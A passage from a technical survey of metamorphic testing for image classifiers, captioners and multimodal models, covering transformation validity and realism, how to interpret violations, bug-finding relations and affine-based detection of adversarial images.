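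Neither count includes computing time. On OFA, a ReIC test took 3.2 to 3.5 seconds per follow-up image, including 2.6 seconds to locate objects. MetaIC took 3.4 seconds and ROME 0.9. Xie and colleagues argue that locating objects automatically takes much less effort than having a person mark them. This is true for new photographs, but people have already marked the objects in COCO. People inspect only the reported pairs, so the human effort needed to find an error depends on precision, which is similar for the three methods, and not on how many follow-up images passed.

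### Cropping and rotation in newer models

Recent tests of multimodal models often use questions about a cropped or rotated picture instead of comparing captions. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* measured how often a model's answer changed. Its crops are much smaller than ReIC's. They remove at most 16 pixels from each side, which trims about 3% off the width of a picture 1,024 pixels wide. The paper groups these crops with added borders of the same sizes. On 560 pictures with seemingly simple questions that models tend to get wrong, at least one of these crops or borders changed GPT-4o's answer for 18% of pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%. Rotating by 30 degrees in either direction changed GPT-4o's answer for 15% and Gemini's for 16%.

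Smaller open models were often less stable when the picture was rotated. On the full set of questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its answer for 30% of pictures, compared with 17% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The authors suggest this sensitivity may come from training on mostly upright images.

These figures count all changed answers, and some changes may be correct when a question is about direction. But many answers also changed for questions that don't depend on orientation. A changed answer is at least a warning sign that the original answer may be wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 78.7% of the unaltered questions overall, but on 88% of those where no visual change affected its answer, which implies an accuracy of about 56% on the rest.

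On another set of questions, small crops and borders changed the same model's answers to 30% of counting questions but only 16% of questions about what an object was. ReIC compares which objects a caption names but not how many of each, so it tests one of the more stable abilities. A version that also compared quantities would probably report more violations.

The best recent evidence on captions comes from the product photographs that Garg and colleagues studied. Bad framing in these photographs corresponds to cropping. The rotated photographs showed the product more than 45 degrees from its normal position, well beyond ReIC's limit. Garg and colleagues counted a caption as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety.

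| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quality problem | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Bad framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |

The missing information doesn't fully explain the drop, because the researchers kept only pictures in which they could identify the product themselves, sometimes after searching for it online. But each row contains different photographs, so some of the drop may come from the products. Cropping and rotating the 729 good photographs would keep the products the same, and the original captions would show whether the model recognised each product before the change. The last row is also a reason to combine transformations, which ReIC applies only one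 at a time.

Larger rotations cause a problem that object sets can't reveal. *RotBench* includes a photograph of a father lying on his back. When the photograph is turned, he appears to be standing, but people can tell from the couch behind him that it has been rotated. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably distinguish pictures turned 90 degrees from those turned 270 degrees. GPT-4o identified 93% of upside-down pictures but only 19% of those turned 270 degrees anticlockwise. Training improved recognition of upside-down pictures, but when recognition of one sideways position improved, recognition of the other got worse.

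A caption that describes the father as standing names the right object and would pass all three of ReIC's rules. A tester has to compare more of the description to catch the error. The thesis on Gemma-3, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, partly does this by judging whether the described people's identity and demographic traits, and the scene around them, stay the same after rotation.

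## Does the altered image still have the answer the test assumes?

A metamorphic relation works only if the follow-up image is valid, meaning that the expected answer still holds for it. Realism is a separate condition, which requires the image to resemble those the system will receive in use. The two are easy to confuse because a clumsy alteration often makes an image both invalid and unrealistic.

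An altered image can be unrealistic and still valid for testing. An elephant pasted into the sky is still an elephant, so a caption that calls it a kite is wrong. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, show the opposite case, an image that is realistic but invalid. A testing tool altered a house number, a 5, until the classifier changed its answer. The result looks like an ordinary house number, but people read it as a 1. If the classifier also answers "1", the test reports an error even though the answer is right.

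An invalid image can cause a false positive. If an image is valid but unrealistic, it can still expose a real failure, and the tester then has to decide how much that failure matters.

Not all researchers use "validity" in this sense. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if people can recognise it as any of the things the classifier is meant to label, so the 5 that became a 1 counts as valid. They measure separately whether the image kept its original label.

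### How often generated images lose their label

Riccio and Tonella ran five tools that search for images a classifier gets wrong. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal numbers a generative network uses to produce pictures. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing, moves the lines and redraws it. Each tool made 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, always starting from a 5, and every tool except DeepJanus also made 20 ImageNet pictures starting from a pizza. Every picture changed the classifier's answer. Then 220 paid workers, two per picture, said what the pictures showed.

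In each cell below, the first figure is the share of pictures that people could recognise. The second is the share of those recognisable pictures that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
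| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not tested |

Sinvad's house-number images most clearly show that an altered image can lose the answer the test assumes. People recognised 90% of them, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so about 8% of the supposed errors were real. The ImageNet figures look much better, but they come from 20 pictures per tool and a single class.

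DLFuzz's 50% on house numbers is odd, because it adds noise meant to be almost invisible, which could hardly turn a 5 into another digit. Many of the house numbers were probably hard to read before they were altered, since the images are only 32 pixels wide and some include part of a neighbouring digit. Riccio and Tonella report no human labels for the unaltered images, so the share that the tools spoiled is unknown. The percentages also leave out images on which the two workers disagreed, which were 24% to 32% of the house numbers.

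A search for errors is biased towards invalid images. A good classifier should change its answer when an alteration turns a 5 into a 1, so a tool that looks for changed answers will collect such images. In an earlier study, Riccio and Tonella found that the images their tool reported were more likely to be invalid when it tested a good system than when it tested a poor one.

Simple arithmetic gives the same result for any metamorphic test. Suppose a share v of the follow-up images is invalid and every invalid image causes a violation. If the system fails on a share e of the valid images, then

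precision = e(1 − v) / [e(1 − v) + v]

If 5% of the altered images are invalid, precision is 88% for a system that fails on 40% of the valid ones, 49% for a system that fails on 5%, and 16% for a system that fails on 1%. A method that worked well on the captioning systems of 2015 could therefore report mostly false positives on a much better model, even though its altered images are no less valid. MetaIC's precision was already lower on VinVL than on the older Show, Attend and Tell.

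### Can software do the checking?

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic checks, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. After training on the same images as the classifier, it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Each check rejects an image if the rebuilt copy differs from the original by more than a set limit. SelfOracle sets the limit so that it would wrongly reject only a chosen share of normal images, here one in 10,000. DAIV also uses images that don't belong, such as clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the limit that best separates them from normal images.

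The checks agreed with people 78% of the time on average, but this figure overstates how well they work. On ImageNet both accepted every picture, including six that people rejected, so they reached 87% accuracy there only because most of the pictures were recognisable. DAIV did worst on DeepXplore's handwritten digits, where it accepted all 18 that people rejected and only 10 of the 75 that people accepted. Every digit in the original collection has a black background, so a little grey behind a legible 5 was enough for DAIV to treat it as unfamiliar.

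Familiarity is closer to realism than to validity, and neither a familiarity check nor a realism check tests whether an altered 5 is still a 5. VLTest (2026) tests this by using a separate multimodal model to judge whether the altered input keeps its expected answer. That model may share weaknesses with the model under test. If both misread a blurred sign in the same way, the check will reject the image as invalid and discard a real failure. People should therefore inspect a sample of the discarded images as well as the reported ones. The sample should be large, because DILLEMA's validity rates, which came from paid workers, differed widely between two samples.

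### Limits based on what people can recognise

If a change can vary in strength, a tester can measure how strong it can get before people stop recognising the object. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, did this with about 2,000 participants and eight changes, including blur, noise and contrast. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant said whether it contained a car. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The ImageNet part produced 80,000 answers, half of them about unaltered photographs.

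The same setting can affect two photographs very differently. Brightening a dark picture may help, while brightening a pale one washes it out. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the visible effect of a change instead of its setting:

Δ = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing estimate of how much of the original picture's information survives. Hu and colleagues' Δ is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and approaches 1 as the picture becomes unrecognisable.

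They then grouped the pictures by Δ and looked for two limits. The first is where people's accuracy drops significantly below their accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the second is where their answers stop matching the answers for the unaltered versions. Here are five of the changes on ImageNet photographs.

| Change | Accuracy holds up to | Answers stay the same up to |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
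| Noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A picture with a Δ of 0.8 is within the accuracy limit for blur, noise and frost but not for contrast. The two limits for contrast are 0.28 and 0.77. Between them, people changed many answers without becoming less accurate overall, presumably because they corrected some mistakes and made new ones. So even for people, an invariance relation can be harder to satisfy than an accuracy target.

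Hu and colleagues turned the limits into two requirements. Within the first limit, a classifier must be at least as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals. Within the second, it must keep its original answers as often as it does under the slightest changes. The second requirement is an invariance relation that needs no labels. It applies to a whole collection of pictures, so one picture that people can't recognise won't decide the result.

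None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some of the shortfalls were tiny. With added noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.1%. The statistical test is also very strict, because a classifier passes only if it clearly does better than required. A classifier whose accuracy didn't change at all would pass about one time in twenty.

The limits depend on the question and the photographs. People can recognise a car through much more blur than they can identify which model of car it is. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on the much smaller pictures of CIFAR-10. VIF also can't measure a rotation or a crop, because it compares the two pictures place by place.

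The experiment would still work for those changes if it used a different scale. A tester could show people photographs at different angles and find where their accuracy drops, instead of choosing 30 degrees by eye. The tester could also find how small a piece of an object people can still name, and use that to set the threshold in ReIC's rule, which treats an object as gone when a fifth of it is left.

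### How natural do the altered photographs look?

Yu and colleagues measured realism directly when they evaluated ROME. They recruited 24 people to rate four groups of 1,000 images from 1 (very unnatural) to 4 (very natural). Three people rated each image.

| Images | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Unaltered COCO photographs | 3.56 |
| ROME, objects removed | 3.33 |
| MetaIC, object inserted without overlap | 1.41 |
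| MetaIC, object inserted with partial overlap | 1.37 |

ROME and MetaIC started from the same 226 photographs, so the choice of photographs can't explain the gap. But ROME has the easier task, because it never removes the largest object and leaves most of the photograph unchanged.

A high average rating doesn't make every image valid. When ROME altered a photograph of a woman feeding a giraffe, the filled-in area made the basket in her hand hard to recognise, and the new caption mentioned a frisbee. Yu and colleagues counted the resulting error report as a false positive. Poor filling caused 19% of ROME's false positives, or about 2% of all its reports.

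SPOLRE rearranges the objects in a picture and repaints it. Liu and colleagues, who developed it, surveyed 120 people, and more than 75% found its images more realistic than those from MetaIC and ROME. But the survey used only ten source photographs. It also didn't ask people to rate real photographs, so it can't show how close any of the generated images came to looking real.

### Asking a model to edit the picture

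Multimodal language models let a tester describe an alteration in words, such as "Put on a pair of glasses for the dog." *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compares such edits with older methods. In three of its four set-ups, a language model such as GPT-4V described how the picture would look after the change, and an image generator then produced that picture. The fourth, InstP2P, used a generator trained to follow editing instructions directly.

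Twenty PhD students scored ten kinds of change, each applied to 50 source pictures, with two students per change. They gave each result three scores from 0 to 5, for whether the requested change had happened, whether everything else had stayed the same, and whether the picture as a whole looked right. Wang and colleagues call the third score "validity", but it mostly measures realism. The second score is a better guide to whether the expected answer still holds. Some of the averages are below.

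| Change | Method | Change made | Rest preserved | Looks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 180 degrees | Ordinary software | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| | GPT-4V | 0.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Add snow to a street | Older image network | 4.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| | GPT-4V | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| | InstP2P | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Put glasses on a dog | GPT-4V | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| | InstP2P | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

GPT-4V is several generations old, so these scores are out of date, but the problem they reveal remains. InstP2P's snowy streets score nearly perfectly for preservation and realism because it returned the pictures almost unchanged. A tester who screened images only on those two scores would keep them all. An invariance test on such a picture then passes without testing anything, and a directional test fails the system for not mentioning snow that isn't there.

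The older network had the opposite problem. It added the snow but redrew the street, so any test that relied on the rest of the scene staying the same would be invalid.

Poor preservation may also inflate the number of errors found. Wang and colleagues used the set-ups to add clothes or bionic legs to dogs in pictures from a collection of 120 breeds, then ran classifiers on the results.

| Set-up | Clothes: rest preserved | Clothes: errors reported | Legs: rest preserved | Legs: errors reported |
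|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 3.0 | 7.7% | 3.0 | 7.7% |
| CogVLM | 2.5 | 8.6% | 3.1 | 10.1% |
| GPT-4V | 2.8 | 5.7% | 3.1 | 9.7% |
| InstP2P | 4.2 | 0.8% | 4.5 | 1.2% |

The errors all come from one classifier, ConvNeXt. The three set-ups that preserved less of the picture than InstP2P produced several times as many errors. A generator that repaints a dog can easily turn it into another breed, and then a new label may be correct. But InstP2P may also have produced fewer errors because it was the least successful at adding the clothes and legs, and an unchanged picture causes no errors.

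Automatic scores were inconclusive. InstP2P ranked clearly best of the four set-ups on the Inception Score but worst on the Fréchet Inception Distance, two common measures of how real generated pictures look. Wang and colleagues explain that both scores mix realism with variety. They also used CLIP to measure how well each edited picture fitted the description "A dog wearing clothes." All four set-ups scored 0.49 or 0.50, with InstP2P slightly ahead, although the students had given it the lowest score for making that change.

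### How each transformation goes wrong

Most of the strange images below come from Xie et al. and Liu et al., who ran MetaIC and ROME and picked bad results to justify their own methods. The examples show which failures are possible but not how often they happen.

| Transformation | What goes wrong | Example | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The object turns into another | A 6 becomes a 9 | Validity |
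| Insertion | The setting is wrong | An oven in a pond, a bus on a plate | Realism |
| Insertion | Nothing holds the object up | An elephant in the sky | Realism |
| Insertion | The size is wrong | A tiny sofa beside a table of fruit | Realism, sometimes validity |
| Removal | Part of the object stays | A cat without a body but with its head | Both |
| Removal | Traces of the object stay | The shadows of removed oranges, a blur in place of a meatloaf | Realism |
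| Removal | The filling creates a new object | A car on a road becomes a dustbin | Validity, and often realism |
| Cropping | The edge cuts through an object | Half a chair | Validity is unclear |
| Repainting | The object changes its identity | A dog becomes another breed | Validity |

Failed removals are the most serious problem for a test, because correct captions can then fail. If ROME leaves the cat's head in the picture, a caption that mentions a cat is right, but it violates the relation, which requires the cat to be gone. If a car turns into a dustbin, a caption that correctly names the dustbin violates a relation that forbids new objects.

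Unrealistic insertions are usually less harmful, because the tester knows what was added, and the correct label for an oven doesn't change when it is placed in a pond. A tiny sofa is harder to judge, because a good caption might leave out something so small. Poor realism can therefore make an image invalid when the expected answer depends on which objects a caption should mention.

A cropped image nearly always looks like a photograph someone could have taken, but people may disagree about whether the caption should mention a chair that has been cut in half. ReIC leaves such objects out of its checks for this reason. Background replacement is disputed because the old background may have been good evidence for the answer.

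### Do failures on strange images matter?

Xie and colleagues argue that a test should simulate real use, and that violations on unrealistic images are less meaningful. Yu and colleagues, who built MetaIC before ROME, think unnatural images are still useful, but that correct captions for natural ones matter more because people with impaired vision rely on those captions.

Systems in use also receive odd images. People upload adverts, film posters and joke edits to social networks, and automatic captioners have to describe them. Real photographs can also be strange. After a flood, for example, there may be a horse on a roof. If a captioner leaves out the horse because horses are rarely seen on roofs, a blind user misses the most important part of the photograph.

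There is also some evidence that errors on artificial images matter. Oscar's scores rose about as much after training on MetaIC's failures as after training on ROME's, although people found MetaIC's images far less natural. The failures that Leclerc and colleagues found on rendered scenes usually recurred in real photographs, though their renderings were made much more carefully than pasted cut-outs.

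A captioner may miss an inserted object because the object is in a strange place or because the image shows signs of editing. An elephant pasted into the sky is in an impossible place, but it also has a hard edge and the wrong lighting. To separate these causes, a tester can paste the same cut-out onto the grass in the same photograph. If the captioner names the elephant on the grass but not in the sky, the setting is probably the cause, and the system may also miss real objects in unexpected places. If it misses both, the edge or the lighting may be the cause, and the tester should try a real photograph of an elephant before drawing any conclusion.

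How much realism matters also depends on who supplies the images. Riccio and Tonella consider tools that add faint pixel noise more relevant to security testing than to ordinary testing, because such noise rarely occurs unless the camera is faulty. But an attacker can add it on purpose. A system that only receives pictures from a fixed factory camera can be tested mainly on realistic images, while a public captioning service should also handle unrealistic ones, such as an elephant in the sky. An invalid image is useless for testing either system, because its expected answer is wrong.

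## When does a violation show a fault in the model?

Some researchers count every violation as a fault. De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, tested software that takes a picture as a query and finds similar pictures in a database. They altered the query in about 50 ways, from rotation to simulated weather. They argue that if an alteration keeps the subject of the picture the same, the software should still find pictures of the same kind of thing, and "any deviation constitutes a detectable fault". In Spieker and Gotlieb's formal version of this view, if a program P doesn't satisfy the relation, the test "has revealed that P is faulty".

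In their definition, a metamorphic relation is a necessary property of the function f that P is meant to compute. If P lacks the property, P doesn't compute f. This works well for the sine program, where f is the sine function. For a classifier, f would have to give every photograph its right label, and no classifier does that. By this standard a single wrong label makes a classifier faulty, so the tester already knows before running any test that every classifier is faulty. In *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) point out that a tester can't file a bug report over one wrong label, because nobody expects a classifier to be right every time.

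De Silva and colleagues also acknowledge that a model cannot be blamed for failing when an alteration destroys the picture's category. Yet one of the four alterations they rank as best at exposing failures cuts the picture into patches and shuffles them. A cat may still be recognisable after shuffling, but someone has to check this before blaming the model.

### Three other explanations

If the two answers differ when the relation requires them to be the same, the transformation may have exposed a weakness in the model, but there are three other possible causes.

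| What went wrong | Example | Did the system make an error? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer for the source image | The label is "cat" for an upright dog and "dog" for the tilted copy | Yes, but on the unaltered image |
| The follow-up image | A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and the label changes to "9" | No |
| The comparison of the answers | One caption says "bird" and the other says "parrot" | No |

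An error on the source image is a real failure, but the transformation didn't cause it, so training the model on transformed images may not fix it. How often source-image errors cause violations depends on the method. They account for only 120 of MetaIC's 16,825 confirmed reports. But when Xie and colleagues stretched photographs and had VinVL caption them, 217 of the 474 confirmed errors were in the captions of the original photographs.

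More follow-up images can help identify which answer is wrong. If a classifier labels an upright photograph "cat" but labels it "dog" after each of five small rotations, the "cat" label is probably wrong. This isn't certain, since a model can make the same mistake on all five rotations.

### A violation rate is not a failure rate

In an invented example, a tester slightly rotates 100 photographs and runs a single-label classifier on both versions of each. All the follow-up images are valid, and the outputs are compared without error.

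| Answer for the source image | Answer for the follow-up image | Pairs | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | No |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 3 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 7 | No |

The test reports 23 violations. Each contains at least one error, because both images in a pair have the same correct label and two different answers can't both match it, so precision is 100%. The test misses seven other pairs in which the classifier made the same mistake twice. It therefore finds 23 of the 30 pairs that contain an error, a recall of about 77%.

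The violation rate of 23% isn't the classifier's failure rate on either set of images. The classifier was wrong on 15 of the source images and 25 of the follow-up images. If a and b are these two numbers, w is the number of pairs with two wrong answers, and d is the number of those in which the wrong answers differ, then

violations = a + b − 2w + d

which gives 15 + 25 − 20 + 3 = 23.

A tester without labels knows only about the 23 violations, but these are enough to set a lower limit on the number of wrong answers. Each violation contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 23 of the 200 answers (11.5%) are wrong. The true figure here is 40 (20%). Violations can't set a useful upper limit, because a classifier that answers "dog" for every photograph never violates an invariance relation.

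The violation rate can even fall when the model gets worse. Suppose an update makes the classifier give the same wrong answer to both images in each of the 15 pairs in the second row. Violations fall from 23 to 8, while wrong answers rise from 40 to 55.

De Silva and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing the category of each picture found with the known category of the query, instead of comparing the two sets of results with each other. In the invented example, this would mean counting the 25 wrong answers for follow-up images, including the seven consistent mistakes. The tester then needs a label for every source image. The count also includes ten images that the classifier got wrong before the rotation, so it doesn't measure the harm done by rotating them.

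### When the comparison is wrong

Of the 18,161 pairs that MetaIC reported, 1,336 were false positives. Some arose because MetaIC's list of classes was too short to match "parrot" with "bird" or "woman" with "person". Yu and colleagues also describe a pair that was flagged because the caption mentioned "a pair of scissors". MetaIC's check requires a singular noun for one new object, and "scissors" has no singular.

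A larger dictionary would solve the problem with "parrot" and "woman", as Yu and colleagues suggest. But if the dictionary merges words into broader classes, the test will miss some errors. For example, if "man" and "woman" both count as "person", the test can't catch a caption that confuses them.

ReIC, the method of Xie and colleagues, compares the meanings of words instead of relying on a fixed list, and this also goes wrong. In one false positive, the source caption described a man in a brown outfit and the follow-up caption a man in an orange shirt. The software treated "outfit" and "shirt" as different objects. (The two colours suggest that one caption may have contained an error after all, but ReIC compares only nouns.)

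Abstract nouns cause other false positives. One caption described a motorcycle in a field "with animals in the background". The next caption left out the word "background", so ReIC reported a missing object. ReIC ignores nouns before "of", such as "group" in "a group of dogs", but this rule doesn't cover "background". Bad word matching can also cause errors earlier in the test, when ReIC locates the objects in the photograph. It may then predict that the wrong objects will disappear.

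Such mistakes matter more when the system under test is good. These are the results for stretched COCO photographs, counted by object.

| System | Confirmed errors | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | 597 | 70 | 89.5% |
| Oscar | 577 | 77 | 88.2% |
| VinVL | 474 | 67 | 87.6% |
| OFA | 306 | 80 | 79.3% |

OFA made about half as many confirmed errors as Show and Tell, an older model, but the number of false positives hardly changed. Most of the false positives came from the comparison software, which was the same for all four systems. A tester who applies an old method to a much better model can therefore expect lower precision, even if every altered image is valid.

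Human checkers aren't perfectly consistent either. Two of MetaIC's developers inspected its reports and reached 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is complete agreement. The three students who looked for errors in ReIC's caption pairs reached 0.88 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure. These scores are good, but they mean that some confirmed errors depended on a discussion about what a caption should say.

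### What is a fault in a trained model?

Once a tester has ruled out an invalid image and a bad comparison, a violation shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not what the developer should repair. Unlike ordinary software, where a wrong answer comes from a mistake in the code, a classifier can give wrong answers even when its code is correct.

Dwarakanath and colleagues list four possible causes of a wrong label: poor training data, a poor network design, training that produced the wrong function, and a bug in the code. They observe that developers nearly always blame the data and collect more of it, which doesn't fix a bug. They therefore want testers to look for bugs first.

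A rotated photograph of a dog is little help with this, because any of the four causes could change the label. The relation expresses what people expect from the classifier, and testing against such expectations is called validation. Verification checks only whether the program correctly carries out the algorithm its developers chose. A correct program trained on bad data may learn to mislabel a bird, and it should still pass verification.

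### Relations that follow from the algorithm

To find bugs, Dwarakanath and colleagues derive relations from the mathematics of the algorithm. Their first program reads handwritten digits with a support vector machine, a method that learns boundaries between classes. The score of an image x is

D(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and training sets the numbers αᵢ and b. In the simplest version, K multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and adds up the results.

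If the tester scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way and trains the program again, K stays the same for every pair of images. For example, K for the three-pixel images (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) is 4 + 10 + 18 = 32. Moving the first pixel to the end gives (2, 3, 1) and (5, 6, 4), and K is 10 + 18 + 4 = 32. The program must therefore give each scrambled digit the same label and score as before. This holds even though people can't read the scrambled digits, because the relation follows from the formula and not from what the picture shows.

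The second program is a ResNet, a convolutional network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. Before it classifies an image, it subtracts the average pixel value μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, which measures how much the pixel values vary. If the tester multiplies every pixel by a positive number k, the average and the standard deviation are also multiplied by k, and

(kx − kμ) / kσ = (x − μ) / σ

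The network therefore receives the same numbers as before and must give the same answer, provided the tester doesn't cut off pixel values at the usual maximum. In a program without this preparatory step, the same change would be an ordinary brightness test, and a changed answer wouldn't prove that the code has a bug.

| Test | Why the answer should stay the same | What a violation suggests |
|---|---|---|
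| Scramble all training and test digits in the same way and retrain | The sum is the same in any order | A bug |
| Double the pixel values for a program that standardises each image | The doubling cancels out | A bug |
| Rotate one photograph of a dog by ten degrees | People still see a dog | A wrong answer with an unknown cause |

Dwarakanath and colleagues also use rotation, but they rotate all the training and test images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network again. The retrained network should do about as well on the rotated test images as the original does on upright ones, because it can use the same filters, rotated. This argument doesn't depend on whether people would recognise the rotated objects. Dwarakanath and colleagues make the same argument for swapping the red, green and blue values throughout the data.

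These two relations are only approximate, because training starts from random values and can give different results. To set a tolerance, Dwarakanath and colleagues measured how much the test loss (how badly the predictions fit the right labels) varied between versions of the data when the code was correct. The largest standard deviation across seven combinations of network and dataset was 4.8, and they counted anything above 9 as a sign of a bug.

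They then planted bugs with a tool that makes small changes to code, such as turning a plus into a minus. Their tests caught 20 of the 28 bugs (71%), but that figure overstates how well the method works. Twelve of the 28 were the same six bugs in two versions of the digit reader, and all six made the program read the labels from the wrong column of a file. The tests caught all twelve. For the ResNet, which is much closer to the image models people use, they caught 8 of 16 and missed all four bugs that changed the network's architecture.

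Dwarakanath and colleagues' experiments took 163 days of computation in total. One training run took about ten hours, even with only a tenth of the training data. They had to fix the random starting values so that two runs of the same code gave the same result. They also had to avoid graphics processors, because results varied on them even with those values fixed.

### When training is random

Most developers do train on graphics processors and don't fix the starting values. Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, therefore let the results vary and test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. They tested two networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, using seven alterations that included slight blurring, mirroring, a 180-degree rotation and a small rectangle outside the chest. For each relation, they did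 the following:

1. They trained the network 30 times on the original X-rays.
2. They altered all the X-rays in the same way and trained it another 30 times.
3. They gave each test X-ray to the first 30 networks and its altered version to the other 30.
4. They compared the two sets of 30 answers.

The simplest comparison is a majority vote. Suppose 25 of the 30 original networks label an X-ray "pneumonia", and 16 of the 30 others give the altered version the same label. Both majorities are for pneumonia, so the relation holds. A chi-square test is more sensitive because it compares the counts. If the alteration made no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur only about 1% of the time. That is below the usual 5% limit, so the result counts as a violation. With 25 and 23 votes, a gap at least as large would occur about half the time, and the relation would hold. Rehman and Izurieta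 also compared the networks' average probabilities, which use more information than the labels do.

Each program contained seven planted bugs, and each way of comparing the answers caught six of them. Comparing average probabilities caught all six in both programs with the rectangle alone.

The bug that escaped made each trained network give every X-ray the same label with the same probabilities, the same kind of error as in the last row of the invented table. Because the output never varied, none of the seven relations could fail. An ordinary test with labels would expose this bug at once. If the label was always "pneumonia", the network would be right on 390 of the 624 test X-rays, or 62.5%.

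Testing each X-ray separately can produce false alarms. If chance alone produces a significant difference 5% of the time, correct code should produce about 31 false alarms among 624 X-rays. Rehman and Izurieta checked beforehand that the alterations didn't significantly change the overall accuracy of the original programs, but this check could miss significant differences on individual X-rays. A tester should first run the whole procedure on code believed to be correct and count the violations it reports.

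The same statistics could be useful for captioning systems whose wording varies between runs. A tester could caption the original and the altered photograph 30 times each and compare how many captions mention the dog. This needs no retraining and would take minutes instead of days.

### Has someone tampered with the image?

A changed answer can also be evidence about the image instead of the model. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues, 2019) uses affine changes to detect adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. The attacker chooses each pixel change to have the greatest effect at that exact position. Moving the picture slightly changes how these alterations line up with the network's calculations, and the false label may disappear.

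Mekala and colleagues trained a network to recognise 15 classes, such as submarines and container ships. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a small amount in the direction that most increases the network's error. They then rotated both the clean and the attacked images by half a degree. The network's confidence in its original answer changed by an average of 0.5 percentage points for clean images and 33 points for attacked ones. For one attacked image, confidence in "submarine" fell from about 73% to 13%.

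Their detector tries 60 strengths of a transformation. At each strength it flags the image if the change in confidence is greater than

M + 1.5S

where M is the average change for clean images at that strength and S is the standard deviation. For a rotation of half a degree, the limit is 0.48 + 1.5 × 2.12, or about 3.7 points. One flag is enough to classify the image as adversarial. These are the results on 2,000 new images.

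| Transformation | Clean images accepted | Attacked images detected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 97% | 79.3% | 88.15% |
| Shear | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Scaling | 100% | 85.3% | 92.65% |
| Translation | 100% | 93.7% | 96.85% |

The perfect scores on clean images are surprising because each image has 60 chances to exceed a limit, and at least one of the 1,000 clean images that Mekala and colleagues used to set the limits did exceed one. That image changed by 74.8 points at the smallest shift, where the limit was about 11, so the detector would have flagged it.

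When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flagged images are clean. Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial and the software uses rotation. Out of a million images, it would flag 793 of the 1,000 adversarial images and 29,970 clean ones. Fewer than 3% of the flagged images would be adversarial.

The detector also depends on a classifier that is stable on clean images, so Mekala and colleagues trained theirs on transformed images. Engstrom and colleagues found that moderate rotations and shifts often mislead ordinary classifiers without any attack, so the detector could raise far more false alarms with such a classifier. It may also miss attacks designed to survive a change of position, such as another team's 3D-printed turtle, which Google's image service labelled a rifle from any camera angle. Mekala and colleagues mention the turtle but tested only one kind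 of attack.

Whether to suspect the image or the model depends mainly on where the image came from. A tester who starts with trusted photographs can rule out an attack and investigate the model. When software receives pictures from strangers, an attack remains possible, so it can be reasonable to have a person check the image. The model has a weakness in either case, since an attack works only because the classifier reacts to changes that people can't see.

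### How many faults are behind the violations?

The number of violations is a poor guide to the number of faults. MetaIC's experiments confirmed errors in 3,781 pairs for Show, Attend and Tell. These pairs came from only 1,000 combinations of a background and an inserted object, each at four levels of overlap, so at least 2,781 of them repeated a combination that had already caused an error.

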